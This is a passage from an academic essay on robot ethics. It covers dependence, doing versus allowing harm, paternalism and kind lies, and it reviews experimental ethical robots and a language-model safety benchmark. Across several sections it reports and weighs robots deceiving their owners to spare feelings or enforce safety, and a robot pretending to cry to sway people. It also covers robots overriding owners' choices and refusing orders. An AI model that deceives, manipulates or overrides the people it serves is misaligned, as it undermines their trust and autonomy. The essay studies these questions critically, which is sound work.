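All three remedies change the robot or what its owner believes about it, but none helps a robot recognize when a healthy habit is turning into dependence. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that research on the ethics of human-robot interaction should look beyond single tasks and one-to-one encounters to a wider range of relationships and dynamics. Attachment is a good example of why this matters, because each act that strengthens it may be kind on its own.

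Suppose a woman talks to her robot every evening. Each conversation makes that evening 0.5 points better on some scale of wellbeing. But it makes every later evening 0.01 points worse, because she rings her friends a little less and they gradually drift away. The table compares her evenings with what they would have been if she had never started, assuming she has talked to the robot on every previous evening.

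| Evening | If she talks to the robot | If she does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 51 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 100 | −0.49 | −0.99 |

From the fifty-second evening on, she is worse off than if she had never started talking to the robot. But talking is 0.5 points better than not talking on any given evening, so a robot that considers only the present evening will always talk to her. If it measures harm against staying silent that evening, it will also find that it has never harmed her. Yet she gains 0.5 points from one conversation that evening and loses 3.65 points from it over the following year.

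A safeguard can deal with this case. The robot could limit its conversations to half an hour or, after several evenings in a row, suggest ringing a friend. The same limit would hurt a housebound woman whose friends have all died. She gives up nothing by talking to the robot, so each evening without a conversation is a net loss of 0.5 points. An explicit ethical agent could treat the two women differently if it could find out which situation each was in, for example by noticing that one of them used to ring her sister on Sundays and has stopped.

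The robot would also have to consider whether she wanted to ring her sister, and whether it should involve itself in that decision at all. She might prefer to set the limit herself, or to ask her daughter to tell her if she seems to be withdrawing. That would leave the judgment with people, but someone would have to be available to make it.

Even a robot that reasoned perfectly would need a realistic value for the 0.01 in the example, which nobody has measured. It could be zero for most people, or negative if practice with a robot makes someone more confident with her friends. The CNRS Ethics Committee recommends large, long-term studies of how robots affect users' autonomy and relationships with other people. Without such studies, neither the designer who sets a limit nor the robot that decides evening by evening can know whether the conversations do more harm than good.

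## Not harming, preventing harm and sparing feelings

Suppose researchers had run those studies, and a robot knew that its evening conversations were costing its owner her friends. It would still need to know whether her friendships were any of its business. A requirement to avoid harm can have at least four strengths, which a pan of hot oil is enough to illustrate:

- **Not causing harm.** The robot must not knock the pan over onto someone.
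- **Not neglecting its task.** If its owner asked it to watch the pan, it must not let the oil catch fire.
- **Rescue.** If a visitor has left the pan on and it starts to burn, the robot must do something, although the pan was never its job.
- **Protecting people from themselves.** If its owner likes frying chips after several glasses of wine, the robot must stop her.

Scheutz does not separate these duties. His 2014 warning that robots will "inflict harm" concerns what they do. The elder-care robot would neglect its task if it left its patient in pain. His example of a robot that finds a wounded person presupposes a duty to rescue. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle count inaction among the choices that can lead to harm. These texts therefore support active harm avoidance, which means choosing actions by their expected harm, including the harm of doing nothing,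 instead of only stopping at preset limits. None of them supports protecting competent people from their own choices, but a robot that counts every harm to its owner, even from risks the owner chose, will do this unless something limits its duty.

The 2017 version of Scheutz's argument puts more weight on norms. In that version, a robot's duty to rescue someone depends partly on whether people expect it to, and researchers can investigate those expectations.

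### Asimov's inaction clause

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". Read literally, the First Law includes all four strengths. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

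Moor thought the laws seemed reasonable at first but would have unexpected results if a robot followed them literally. A robot that people wanted as a servant might have to travel the world preventing harm to strangers. It might also interfere with its owner's plans, because most plans involve some risk.

The ranking of the laws makes both problems worse. The owner cannot call the robot home or tell it to let her climb a ladder, because her orders rank below the First Law. The First Law also sets no minimum for how likely or serious the harm must be. Moor's two objections need different remedies. A limit on how far the robot must go to find people in danger would stop it from roaming the world, but the robot would still take away the ladder. Preventing that requires an exception for risks that people choose for themselves.

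Asimov explored what happens without the inaction clause in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). People at a research base work for short periods near radiation that destroys robots' brains but doesn't harm people in that time. The robots keep rushing in to save them, so the base orders some robots built with a First Law that forbids only injuring people. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide to let it fall on him.

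### Doing harm and allowing it

The First Law treats injuring people and letting them come to harm alike, but most people don't, and the philosopher Philippa Foot tried to explain why. In a 1984 essay, she compared two rescues. In one, a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide has to leave someone else who needs help. In the other, the driver can reach the five only by running over a person trapped on the road. In both cases one person dies and five are saved, but only the first rescue seems permissible. For Foot, people do harm when they start a harmful sequence of events or keep it going, and allow harm when they remove something that was holding such a sequence back or fail to stop one already under way. Doing harm usually requires a stronger justification than allowing it. In the second case, Asimov's law forbids the driver both to run over the one and to abandon the five, so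 it doesn't settle what the driver should do.

James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the child slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith. One pair of cases cannot show that the difference never matters, and Jones's motive is as bad as Smith's. But Jones could have saved the child with almost no effort or risk, and a robot can often prevent harm as easily.

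Machines complicate the distinction because they often carry on until something stops them. Warren Quinn (1989) imagined a train on automatic control that is hurrying to a rescue. The person in the cab sees someone trapped on the track and does not brake. Quinn counted this as doing harm, because the train kills by going where the person in the cab wants it to go. By the same reasoning, a vacuum robot that keeps driving towards a cat's tail would harm the cat even if its software issued no new command. Stopping can also do harm. If a care robot is lifting a man out of bed and a safety cut-out makes it let go halfway, it has done more than withdraw its help, because he was safe until it lifted him.

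Quinn defended the distinction by appealing to people's authority over their own lives and bodies, an idea that Fiona Woollard later developed. This authority means that others may not injure a person just because it would do more good overall, or demand her help so often that her life is hardly her own. The first limit protects the people around a robot as much as those around a human being, but the second does not protect the robot, because it has no life of its own to lead. So a robot may owe people more help than a human bystander does, but this gives it no greater permission to harm one person for the sake of others.

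### How much a robot should do as a bystander

Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond ought to do so, even if it ruins their clothes. English and American law generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger, but French law makes it a crime to withhold help that one could give without risk to oneself or others. A robot has no life or belongings of its own to risk, so the usual excuses for bystanders seem not to apply to it.

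Some of the burden of a rescue falls on the robot's owner rather than on the robot. If the robot wades into the pond, she may lose an expensive machine, and if it goes out looking for drowning children, she may have nobody to help her when she falls. These risks to the owner answer Moor's first objection better than the robot's own convenience would. They do not excuse the robot from rescuing a child drowning in front of it, because a child's life matters more than the price of a robot.

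A robot's role should limit how far it looks for danger. A lifeguard has to watch the whole beach, but other people there need to help only if they notice someone in difficulty. If a companion robot had a lifeguard's duty towards the whole street, it would have a reason to watch the neighbours through their windows. It should watch for the dangers its job covers and respond to other emergencies only if it happens to notice them.

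The robot's competence limits what it should do when it responds. Suppose it sees its owner lying on the floor. She may have fallen, or she may be doing her back exercises. If intervening saves 20 points of wellbeing when the danger is real and loses *c* points when it is not, the robot should intervene if the probability of real danger, *p*, satisfies 20*p* > *c*(1 − *p*), or *p* > *c*/(20 + *c*).

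| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Smallest probability that justifies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask whether she is all right | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Phone her daughter | 1 | 4.8% |
| Lift her up | 5 | 20% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a robot should usually ask first. They also make lifting her look better than it is. If she has broken her hip, lifting her could injure her further, and the robot would cause harm while trying to prevent it.

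Consent is the main limit on protecting people from themselves. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that someone may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is only a risk and the man knows about it, he may decide for himself whether to cross. Joel Feinberg later called interventions like pulling the man back soft paternalism, as opposed to hard paternalism, which overrides an informed and voluntary choice.

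A robot could apply the same rule to the ladder by telling its owner that a rung is loose and then, if she still wants to climb, holding the ladder steady. But it is hard to judge whether her choice is voluntary when she is drunk, feverish or in the early stages of dementia. A robot that treats every risky choice as evidence of confusion would be a hard paternalist in practice, regardless of its rule. Consent also covers only risks to the person who gives it, so an owner can accept the risk of ruining her own supper but not the risk that a burning pan poses to the flat upstairs.

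### What people expect of robots

In 2015, Malle, Scheutz and three colleagues published the first experiments comparing how people morally judge robots and humans. Participants read about a coal mine where a runaway train will kill four miners. A repairman, or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", can switch the train onto a side track, where it will kill one. Some participants read that the agent switched the train, and others read that it did not.

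Scheutz and Malle report that in the second experiment, 49% of participants thought it wrong for the human to switch the train and 15% thought it wrong not to. For the robot, only 13% thought it wrong to switch and 30% thought it wrong not to. People seem to give robots a stronger duty to act, but this pattern has only partly held up.

Two later papers repeated the comparison. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) added drawings of the agents. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compared people in Japan and the United States. The table gives the average blame on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (the most possible).

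| Experiment | Human acts | Human does not act | Robot acts | Robot does not act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 study | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment, mechanical robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment, mechanical robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and US | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

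In every row, people blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz also describe the earlier finding as people blaming robots more for inaction than for action. The 2015 and 2021 figures in the table do not fit that description, because the robot still got more blame for killing one miner than for letting four die.

People also do not consistently judge robots differently from humans. In Malle and Scheutz's first experiment, the difference disappeared when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner". Their second experiment, with 941 people, did not replicate the difference. People judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human, although the direct comparison between the two robots did not reach statistical significance. Scheutz and Malle then gave 199 people a version in which hitting the one miner slows the train, so that his death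 is the means of saving the others instead of a side effect. In this version, 36% thought it wrong to act and 16% thought it wrong not to, with no difference between human and robot.

People can also judge an action about equally permissible for a robot and a human but blame them differently. In the 2015 study, 73.5% thought it permissible for the robot to switch the train and 65.4% thought it permissible for the human, but Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the difference could easily be due to chance. In their own second experiment, where the agent saves the four by opening a chute that drops another worker to his death, Americans were about equally likely to permit it for a robot (54.8%) and a human (56.8%). Japanese students permitted it more often for the robot (50.6% against 39.7%). In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz also found that people applied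 the same norms to humans and artificial agents in a military dilemma but blamed them to different degrees.

Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine why a human would refuse to kill someone but find it harder to imagine a robot's reasons. If so, people blame the robot more because they excuse it less, not necessarily because they think it has a stronger duty. In the second experiment, 25.1% of the Americans and 18.7% of the Japanese who read about a robot denied that it was a proper target of moral judgment, for example because it was only following its program.

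Another problem with the mine dilemma is that it always sets saving more people against doing nothing. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, removed the option of doing nothing. Two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and a lifeguard, human or robot, has time to save either the pair or the fisherman. People judged the robot more favourably for saving the innocent fisherman than for saving the two who had caused the accident. When all three were equally innocent or equally at fault, people judged it more favourably for saving the two. People therefore don't simply want robots to save as many lives as possible.

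These findings are in some tension with the broader conclusion of *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), based on more than 80 randomised experiments, that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. Saving two people is a better outcome than saving one, unless who deserved to be saved counts as part of the outcome.

An experiment by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, which Sundvall and colleagues describe, is closer to the choices a home robot will face than dilemmas about diverting a train. People judged robot nurses more harshly than human nurses for forcibly medicating a patient. When the robot refused to do so, they judged it at least as favourably as a human nurse. This is evidence that people don't want robots to protect patients by force, whatever they think about robots rescuing people.

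### Herbie's lies

Asimov's short story "Liar!" (1941) applies the First Law to feelings. The robot Herbie can read minds, so he knows what people hope to hear. He falsely tells Susan Calvin that the colleague she secretly loves feels the same way, and falsely tells a mathematician that the director has resigned and named him as successor. Calvin finds out that her colleague is about to marry someone else, and realises that Herbie counts hurt feelings as harm and lies to prevent them.

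She then confronts Herbie with a dilemma. The director and the mathematician want to know what went wrong in his assembly. Telling them would humiliate them, because a machine would have solved a problem that they could not, but withholding the answer would also hurt them. Calvin repeats the dilemma until Herbie breaks down.

Herbie makes two mistakes. He breaks down because his law forbids every option without ranking the harms, and Scheutz's list of forbidden actions had the same problem. A robot that compared the harms would tell the two men the answer, because their pride would recover. Herbie's earlier mistake is to consider only how people feel when he speaks to them. Calvin is happy for a few days, then far more humiliated than she would have been by the truth. Even a robot that cared only about feelings should have told her the truth or avoided the subject.

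### Kind lies

Fixing those mistakes would not make a robot honest. It would only make it lie more carefully.

There is a reasonable case for letting a social robot lie to spare someone's feelings. People often tell white lies, and someone who never did might seem cruel. Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell argued in 2017 that social robots need to be able to deceive, because ordinary human conversation depends on deception, and that the motive behind a deception matters more than whether a statement is false. Carers of people with dementia often have to decide whether to lie. A woman who asks where her dead husband is, for example, may grieve again each time someone tells her he has died. In a British survey from 2006, nearly all of 112 care staff said they had lied to residents, often to spare them distress.

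People seem to accept some robot lies that spare feelings. Andres Rosero and colleagues (2024) gave each of 498 people one of three stories. In one, a robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will be home soon. In another, a cleaning robot secretly films someone, and in the third, a shop robot falsely complains of pain while moving furniture. Participants were most approving of the lie to the woman with Alzheimer's, which many justified by saying that it spared her pain, and most disapproving of the secret filming. But they were onlookers judging a lie that the story presented as kind. A woman who learns that her own robot has lied to her has less reason to trust its motive.

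Lies also weaken the comfort a robot can give when it tells the truth. Suppose a woman practises the piano and plays well on 60% of days. If her robot praises her only when she has played well, its praise is proof that she did. If it also praises her on half of the bad days, the probability that praise follows good playing falls to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. If it praises her every day, the probability is just the original 60%, so once she understands the robot's habits, its praise cannot reassure her even on her best days.

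The same is true of white lies between friends, but a manufacturer can give every robot it sells the same policy on lying. If the policy becomes public, owners everywhere will doubt their robots' reassurances. If the company keeps it secret, owners cannot object to it, and the company can extend it to lies that serve its own interests, such as telling an owner that her subscription is good value. Even if she never detects a lie, like the one about the son's Sunday calls, the robot is managing her beliefs without her consent. This goes beyond the complaint that a robot's friendly manner is deceptive, because the robot states something false about her own life.

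The arguments against kind lies therefore support a general rule more strongly than they count against every particular lie. A robot can usually be tactful without lying. It can praise the slow movement, which did go well, or say nothing until she asks. An owner could also agree to some lies beforehand, as people do when they ask their family to organise a surprise party. The hardest cases involve people who never gave that consent and no longer can. The family and carers, who know what the person was like, should then decide, rather than a robot that has calculated how the person will react.

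### When sparing feelings costs something else

A lie that spares someone's feelings can also keep her from making decisions that depend on the truth. Suppose a woman asks her robot whether she is becoming forgetful. Its records show that she has left the stove on four times this month, compared with once in all of last year. If the robot says she is fine, it spares her distress that evening, but she may lose the chance to see a doctor early or to choose who will manage her money while she still can. The robot should tell her, gently and with the evidence. If she would rather not know, she can tell the robot so in advance, but it would still have to decide what to do about the stove, because leaving it on endangers her neighbours.

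Physical safety does not always outweigh feelings. Suppose an old man hates his walking frame, and each reminder to use it humiliates him a little, causing 0.2 points of harm. Ten reminders a day cause 2 points. If they reduce his chance of a bad fall that day from 0.3% to 0.2%, and such a fall would cause 500 points of harm, they prevent only 0.5 points on average. A robot that weighs harm should remind him only when the danger is greatest, such as when he gets up in the dark.

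Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard (2023) studied a lie that served safety at the expense of autonomy. In a driving simulation, participants had to rush a friend to hospital. A robotic assistant falsely told them that it had detected police ahead and advised them to drive slowly. Of the 20 people who took part in person, 45% did not speed. Afterwards the robot gave one of several responses, none of which fully restored trust. A plain apology that did not admit to lying worked best, perhaps because it let people assume that the robot had made an honest mistake. The robot could have said, truthfully, that speeding was dangerous and left the decision to the driver. A driver who had caught it lying about the police might ignore a later warning that was true.

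A lie that most onlookers would approve of can also bring comfort and safety into conflict. Suppose the woman with Alzheimer's believes the robot when it tells her that her husband will be home soon, and late on a winter night she puts on her coat to meet him at the station. The robot then has to let her go, contradict itself or bar the door. If it had instead asked her about him, it might have comforted her just as well, and she would have had no reason to go out.

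## Robots built to weigh harm, and how they did in tests

Robots built to weigh harm have faced simpler situations than the invented case of the woman who puts on her coat to meet her dead husband. Their cases have included a missed pill, a hole in the floor and a stove left on. When Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019) introduced a journal issue on machine ethics, they knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories and all with very limited ethics. Language models have since let robots judge a much wider range of situations.

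A robot that reasons about ethics might do well in a test, but a robot with good safeguards and no moral reasoning might do just as well in the same situations. Whether a test supports Scheutz's argument therefore depends partly on what the experimenters compared the robot with.

### The medication reminder

The Andersons wrote a program called EthEl for the care of elderly people. It decides when to remind a patient to take her medicine and when to tell a doctor or other overseer that she is ignoring the reminders. It considers three duties from medical ethics: not harming the patient, doing her good and respecting her autonomy. Each possible action has a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

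These duties often conflict, so the Andersons had a program learn which should take priority. It learned from a similar dilemma, in which a patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept her decision or try again to change her mind. The cases differ in whether her decision is fully autonomous, how much harm it would do and how much benefit she would lose. Harm and lost benefit can each be none, some or a lot, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cases.

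The learning program received four cases with the right answers, and the same four with the answers reversed as examples of mistakes. It began with the rule that any action is better than any other, and narrowed the rule until it fitted the right answers and excluded the wrong ones. The resulting principle was that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Refusing an antibiotic out of an irrational fear would meet both conditions. The principle gave the right answer in the other 14 cases.

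EthEl applies this principle to reminders and treats a call to the overseer like a second attempt to persuade the patient. For each medicine, the doctor enters when it is due, the greatest harm and loss of benefit that missing it could cause, and how many hours each would take to develop. As time passes, EthEl raises the scores for reminding the patient and notifying the overseer and lowers the scores for doing nothing.

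In this example, which uses invented thresholds and ignores benefits, EthEl reminds the patient when the harm level reaches 0.5 and notifies the overseer when it reaches 1.

| Medicine | Greatest harm | Hours until then | Reminder | Notification, if she ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart drug | 2 | 8 | After 2 hours | After 4 hours |
| Antibiotic | 1 | 20 | After 10 hours | After 20 hours |
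| Vitamin | 0 | – | Never | Never |

If the heart drug is due at noon, its harm level is only 0.25 at one o'clock, so EthEl waits. It reminds her at two and calls the doctor at four.

A score of 14 out of 14 is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always accepted refusals would be right in 61% of cases without any learning. Under the learned principle, a health worker should accept the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases and try again in the other 7.

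The Andersons also assumed that experts in medical ethics agree about these cases. They later asked five ethicists to judge decisions by GenEth, their more general program, in several domains. Winfield, Michael and colleagues report that agreement ranged from 75% to 100%. The ethicists disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma EthEl's principle came from.

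EthEl represents the physical harm of missing a medicine, using a doctor's estimate. It has no score for emotional harm, so if its reminders humiliate the patient, this counts at most as a loss of autonomy. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2019), the Andersons and Vincent Berenz added duties, including one to keep the patient from going too long without interaction. That duty comes closer to representing loneliness, although time without interaction is only a rough measure of it.

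The test measured whether ethicists agreed with the program, so it doesn't show whether patients would miss fewer doses than with an ordinary alarm. There is reason to expect little difference, because EthEl's choices depend only on the doctor's numbers and whether the patient has taken her medicine. Someone could therefore work out the times in advance and set an alarm that phones the doctor. That alarm would protect the patient equally well, though the principle saves people from having to choose the times for each new drug and provides reasons for them.

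### The consequence engine

Winfield's robot works out the consequences of its actions for itself. He explains on Robohub that consequences have the advantage that a robot can estimate them by simulation, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. He calls the part that does this a consequence engine. It repeats the following steps about twice a second:

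1. List the actions that the robot could take next.
2. Simulate each one, assuming that any person nearby keeps going in the same direction.
3. Score the outcome for the robot and for the person.
4. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, choose an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise, choose the action with the least bad outcome for the person.

In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu illustrate this with a person walking towards a hole. A safe outcome scores 0, a collision scores 4 and a fall into the hole scores 10.

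| Robot's next action | Outcome for robot | Outcome for person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A robot programmed to protect only itself would turn left or stand still. Winfield's robot turns right and bumps into the person, because a collision is the best available outcome for that person. The designers made the main moral judgment when they scored a collision as less bad than a fall, and the robot predicts which action would lead to each outcome.

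The experimenters used small wheeled robots, some of which played the humans, and a virtual hole. When the ethical robot was alone, it avoided the hole and reached its goal. When one robot playing a human was moving toward the hole, the ethical robot left its route and headed that robot off.

When two humans were in danger, the robot often set off towards one, then detected the other and changed direction. In 14 of 33 trials, it lost so much time this way that both fell in. In the other trials, it saved one of them, and occasionally both.

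Suppose the robot starts halfway between Anna and Ben, four seconds from each, and both will reach the hole in six seconds. If it goes straight to either, it arrives with two seconds to spare. Instead, it heads towards Anna for one second and then towards Ben for two. It is now three seconds from Ben and can only just save him. If it turns back towards Anna, it will reach neither in time.

The robot switches back and forth because it has no preference between the two people and no memory of having chosen one, so a small change in its predictions can reverse its decision. Its designers could make it finish whatever rescue it starts, but then it would keep going towards Anna even if she stopped by herself. It would be better to add a small penalty to the score of any plan that requires turning round. The robot would then turn round only if the other plan were better by more than the penalty.

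Critics often call such machines "safety plus", meaning that they are safer than usual but not ethical. Winfield, Michael and colleagues reply with the example of a passer-by who stops a child who is looking at her phone from walking into a hole in the pavement. This keeps her safe, but it is also a moral act, because the passer-by foresees the fall and acts out of care for her. They concede that robots have no intentions, and say that an ethical robot embodies the good intentions of its designers. But a railing round the hole also embodies good intentions, so by that reasoning it would be ethical too. A better reply is that the robot, unlike a railing, foresees the fall and acts to prevent it.

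The consequence engine represents only physical harm, in three grades. The score for a collision does not depend on who the person is, or on the fright they would probably feel if a robot suddenly drove into them. Winfield, Michael and colleagues point out that a frail person is at greater risk than a fit one, and that a nurse's presence changes what a care robot should do. They say robots have difficulty perceiving such things accurately, even in a controlled environment.

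These trials varied the number of humans from none to two, but did not include a robot with a simple reflex to block anyone heading for the hole. Such a robot might have done just as well with one human. With two, it might have done better if it blocked the nearest person before responding to the other. A simulation should have more of an advantage where the right response varies, for example when blocking someone would push them into traffic.

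### Checks before obeying an order

Scheutz's laboratory has concentrated on norms. In *"Sorry, I can't do that"* (2015), Gordon Briggs and Scheutz describe a robot that checks five conditions before it obeys an order:

1. **Knowledge.** Does the robot know how to do it?
2. **Capacity.** Is it physically able to?
3. **Goals and timing.** Can it do it now, given its other goals?
4. **Role.** Does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to obey?
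5. **Norms.** Would doing it break a norm?

In one demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands on a table and its operator tells it to walk forward. The robot is able to walk, but refuses because it predicts that it would fall off the edge. When the operator promises to catch it, the robot no longer expects to come to harm, so it walks. In another demonstration, the operator tells the robot to turn off its obstacle detection, and it refuses because he lacks the authority to order this.

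The robot gives a reason for each refusal, which helps the operator decide how to respond. If the robot doesn't know how to do something, the operator can teach it. If it refuses because of a norm, the operator should reconsider the order or explain why the norm doesn't apply.

Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams found in 2019 that when a robot asked a clarifying question about an immoral order, people came to see the action as more permissible. A robot that asks which of two people it should hit seems willing to hit one of them. A robot should therefore check whether an order violates its norms before it asks for details.

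In the table demonstration, the harm is to the robot itself, but the fifth check could also include norms about hurting people. These could cover emotional harm if someone wrote the norm and gave the robot a way to predict what would upset a person. The mechanism worked in a few prepared conversations, but the demonstration didn't measure how often it would refuse the right orders in a home. The robot also doesn't check whether the operator is paying attention before accepting the promise to catch it. If the order endangered a child instead, a false "I'm holding her" could remove the robot's only reason to refuse.

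A simpler safeguard, like the sensors that stop even cheap vacuum robots at the top of the stairs, would have kept this robot on the table. But a robot with only such a sensor would stop even when someone was ready to catch it. Reasoning lets the robot do something useful that a fixed stop would prevent, but it doesn't make the robot safer than the sensor would.

### A robot that begs

A robot could also try to talk a person out of a bad order. In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014), Briggs and Scheutz tested whether this works. A small humanoid robot had built a tower out of cans, and participants had to order it to knock down several towers, including that one. The robot obeyed some participants but protested to others that it had just built the tower. If they insisted, it acted more and more distressed and eventually seemed to cry.

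The protests significantly reduced how often participants had the robot finish the task. They also made participants less comfortable giving the order. In a later experiment, the laboratory found that a protest in words could work even if the robot did not speak it aloud.

No one would have lost anything if the tower fell, and the robot did not weigh harms to decide whether to protest. The experiment therefore shows that a robot's distress can influence people, whether or not the robot is right. A robot might cry in the same way if it were told to throw away spoiled food.

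This method also causes emotional harm to prevent another harm. The participants felt uncomfortable because the robot appeared to suffer, although nothing suggests that it did. An owner who is attached to her robot would probably find its crying harder to ignore than participants who had just met it. Briggs and Scheutz discuss the ethical pitfalls of using displays of emotion to influence what people do. Unlike crying, saying "the baby is asleep in there" gives the owner a reason she can check.

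Jaeeun Shim, Ronald Arkin and Michael Pettinatti built another early robot to deal with distress between people. It mediates conversations between a patient and a healthcare adviser. Winfield, Michael and colleagues write that the robot detects how loudly the patient is speaking and whether he stands up to leave, and intervenes with speech and gestures. If the adviser asks him to take a medicine, the robot might also warn that his records show a bad reaction to it.

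The mediator is relevant to Scheutz's argument because its triggers are so simple. A microphone and a volume threshold can respond to shouting without any model of what the patient feels. They would also respond to a patient who speaks loudly because he is hard of hearing, and would miss one who is silent out of shame, unless the designers added a rule for silence. Shim and colleagues did include a test scenario with a quiet patient. Each such rule covers one sign of distress that someone anticipated, as with the microphone that could teach a vacuum robot to avoid hurting cats.

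### Putting weights on norms

A robot can use the five checks to determine whether an order breaks a norm, but not to decide what to do when every option breaks one. Daniel Kasenberg and Scheutz address this problem in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2018). Their system represents norms in temporal logic, which can express what must be true always, eventually or whenever something else is true. Each norm has a weight, and the robot has a model of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. If the robot cannot satisfy all its norms, it may suspend one for a time, with a penalty that depends on the norm's weight. It looks for the plan with the lowest expected penalty.

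Suppose a vacuum robot has two norms. The floor should be clean, with a penalty of 1 for each minute it is dirty, and the robot should make no noise while the baby is asleep, with a penalty of 6 for each noisy minute. Cleaning takes four minutes. If the robot cleans now, the penalty is 4 × 6 = 24 for the noise and 4 for the dirt, or 28 in total. If the baby will wake in 20 minutes, the penalty for waiting is 20 + 4 = 24, so the robot waits. If the baby will sleep for another 40 minutes, the penalty for waiting is 40 + 4 = 44, so the robot cleans now.

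If both are equally likely, waiting has an expected harm of 34, and the robot again cleans now. A parent might reasonably object that no amount of dust justifies waking a baby. The designers could raise the weight for noise, but with any finite weight the robot would still clean if the floor stayed dirty for long enough. They could instead rank quiet above cleanliness, as ETHAN ranks its ethical concerns, but then the robot would never clean near a sleeping baby, even if somebody had broken a glass.

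The weights would let the elder-care robot weigh the patient's pain against medicating without permission, which deontic logic did not allow. The moral question then becomes how large the weights should be. In related work, Kasenberg and Scheutz had a program infer norms from examples of behaviour, which would help if the examples showed good behaviour.

In this system, harm is whatever the norms forbid. A designer can include emotional harm by adding a norm such as "do not leave the patient in distress", but only if the robot can tell when the patient is distressed. Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the system in a simulated vacuum-cleaning task as a proof of concept. The test showed that a robot can calculate a consistent answer when norms conflict, but not that it would cause people in a real home less harm than a quieter vacuum cleaner on a timer.

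### Language models with a written constitution

For all the robots described so far, designers had to choose the relevant harms and norms and put them in a form that a computer could use. Designers can give a language model its rules in ordinary English. Asimov's robots in *Runaround* followed laws written this way, but until recently roboticists had no way to program such laws.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls such a list of rules a constitution. It also introduces ASIMOV, a benchmark for testing whether models recognise undesirable instructions. For each check, the model receives the constitution, a picture, a description of the situation and an instruction. Its response must state whether the instruction violates the constitution, why, which rule it breaks and what the robot should do instead.

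In one example, a robot chef preparing a customer's meal is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that this violated a rule requiring the robot to deal with hazards, because an unattended stove is a fire hazard. It proposed turning off the stove first. Human judges had also labelled the instruction undesirable.

The researchers generated most of the rules automatically. They began with an ordinary photograph of a home or office, had a model suggest something that would make the scene more dangerous, such as a chainsaw or a small child, and produced a new picture with it added. The model then wrote good, neutral and bad instructions for the scene, and rules to prevent the bad ones. The researchers used another process to find exceptions to the rules. Asimov's First Law, for example, might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because it injures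 the patient, so the model amended the law to allow for minimising harm.

Some of these rules cover emotional harm. Under one constitution, the robot must avoid actions that could cause people "harm, distress, or confusion", and others require it to respect privacy and obtain consent. ASIMOV's labels also cover more than injury, since they record whether people find an instruction undesirable. But the results do not show separately how well the models recognised distress.

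The table gives the percentage of instructions on which Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels. A different constitution scored highest in each column.

| Constitution | All of ASIMOV | Questions based on injury reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.6% | 89.7% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 87.6% |
| Highest reported score | 88.8% | 94.7% |

Good rules therefore seem to help a little, but the researchers compared 339 constitutions, so the best score is partly luck. The injury questions included only 163 instructions with human labels, so the five-point improvement on them amounts to about eight answers. Some rules made the results worse. One generated list of 32 rules scored 79.1% on the whole benchmark, and ten rounds of amendments lowered the score for Asimov's three laws from 85.1% to 81.5%.

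The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with no constitution is also not quite fair. Without a constitution, the model had to classify instructions by whether they were undesirable, which is a vaguer criterion than whether they break a rule.

This test is still closer than the earlier ones to the comparison needed for Scheutz's argument, because it compared the same model with and without explicit principles. But even without a constitution, the model had learned a great deal about right and wrong from its training, and the researchers asked it for a moral judgment. It was therefore not equivalent to a robot with safeguards and no moral reasoning. The results are evidence about whether written principles improve a model's moral judgment, not about whether a robot needs such judgment.

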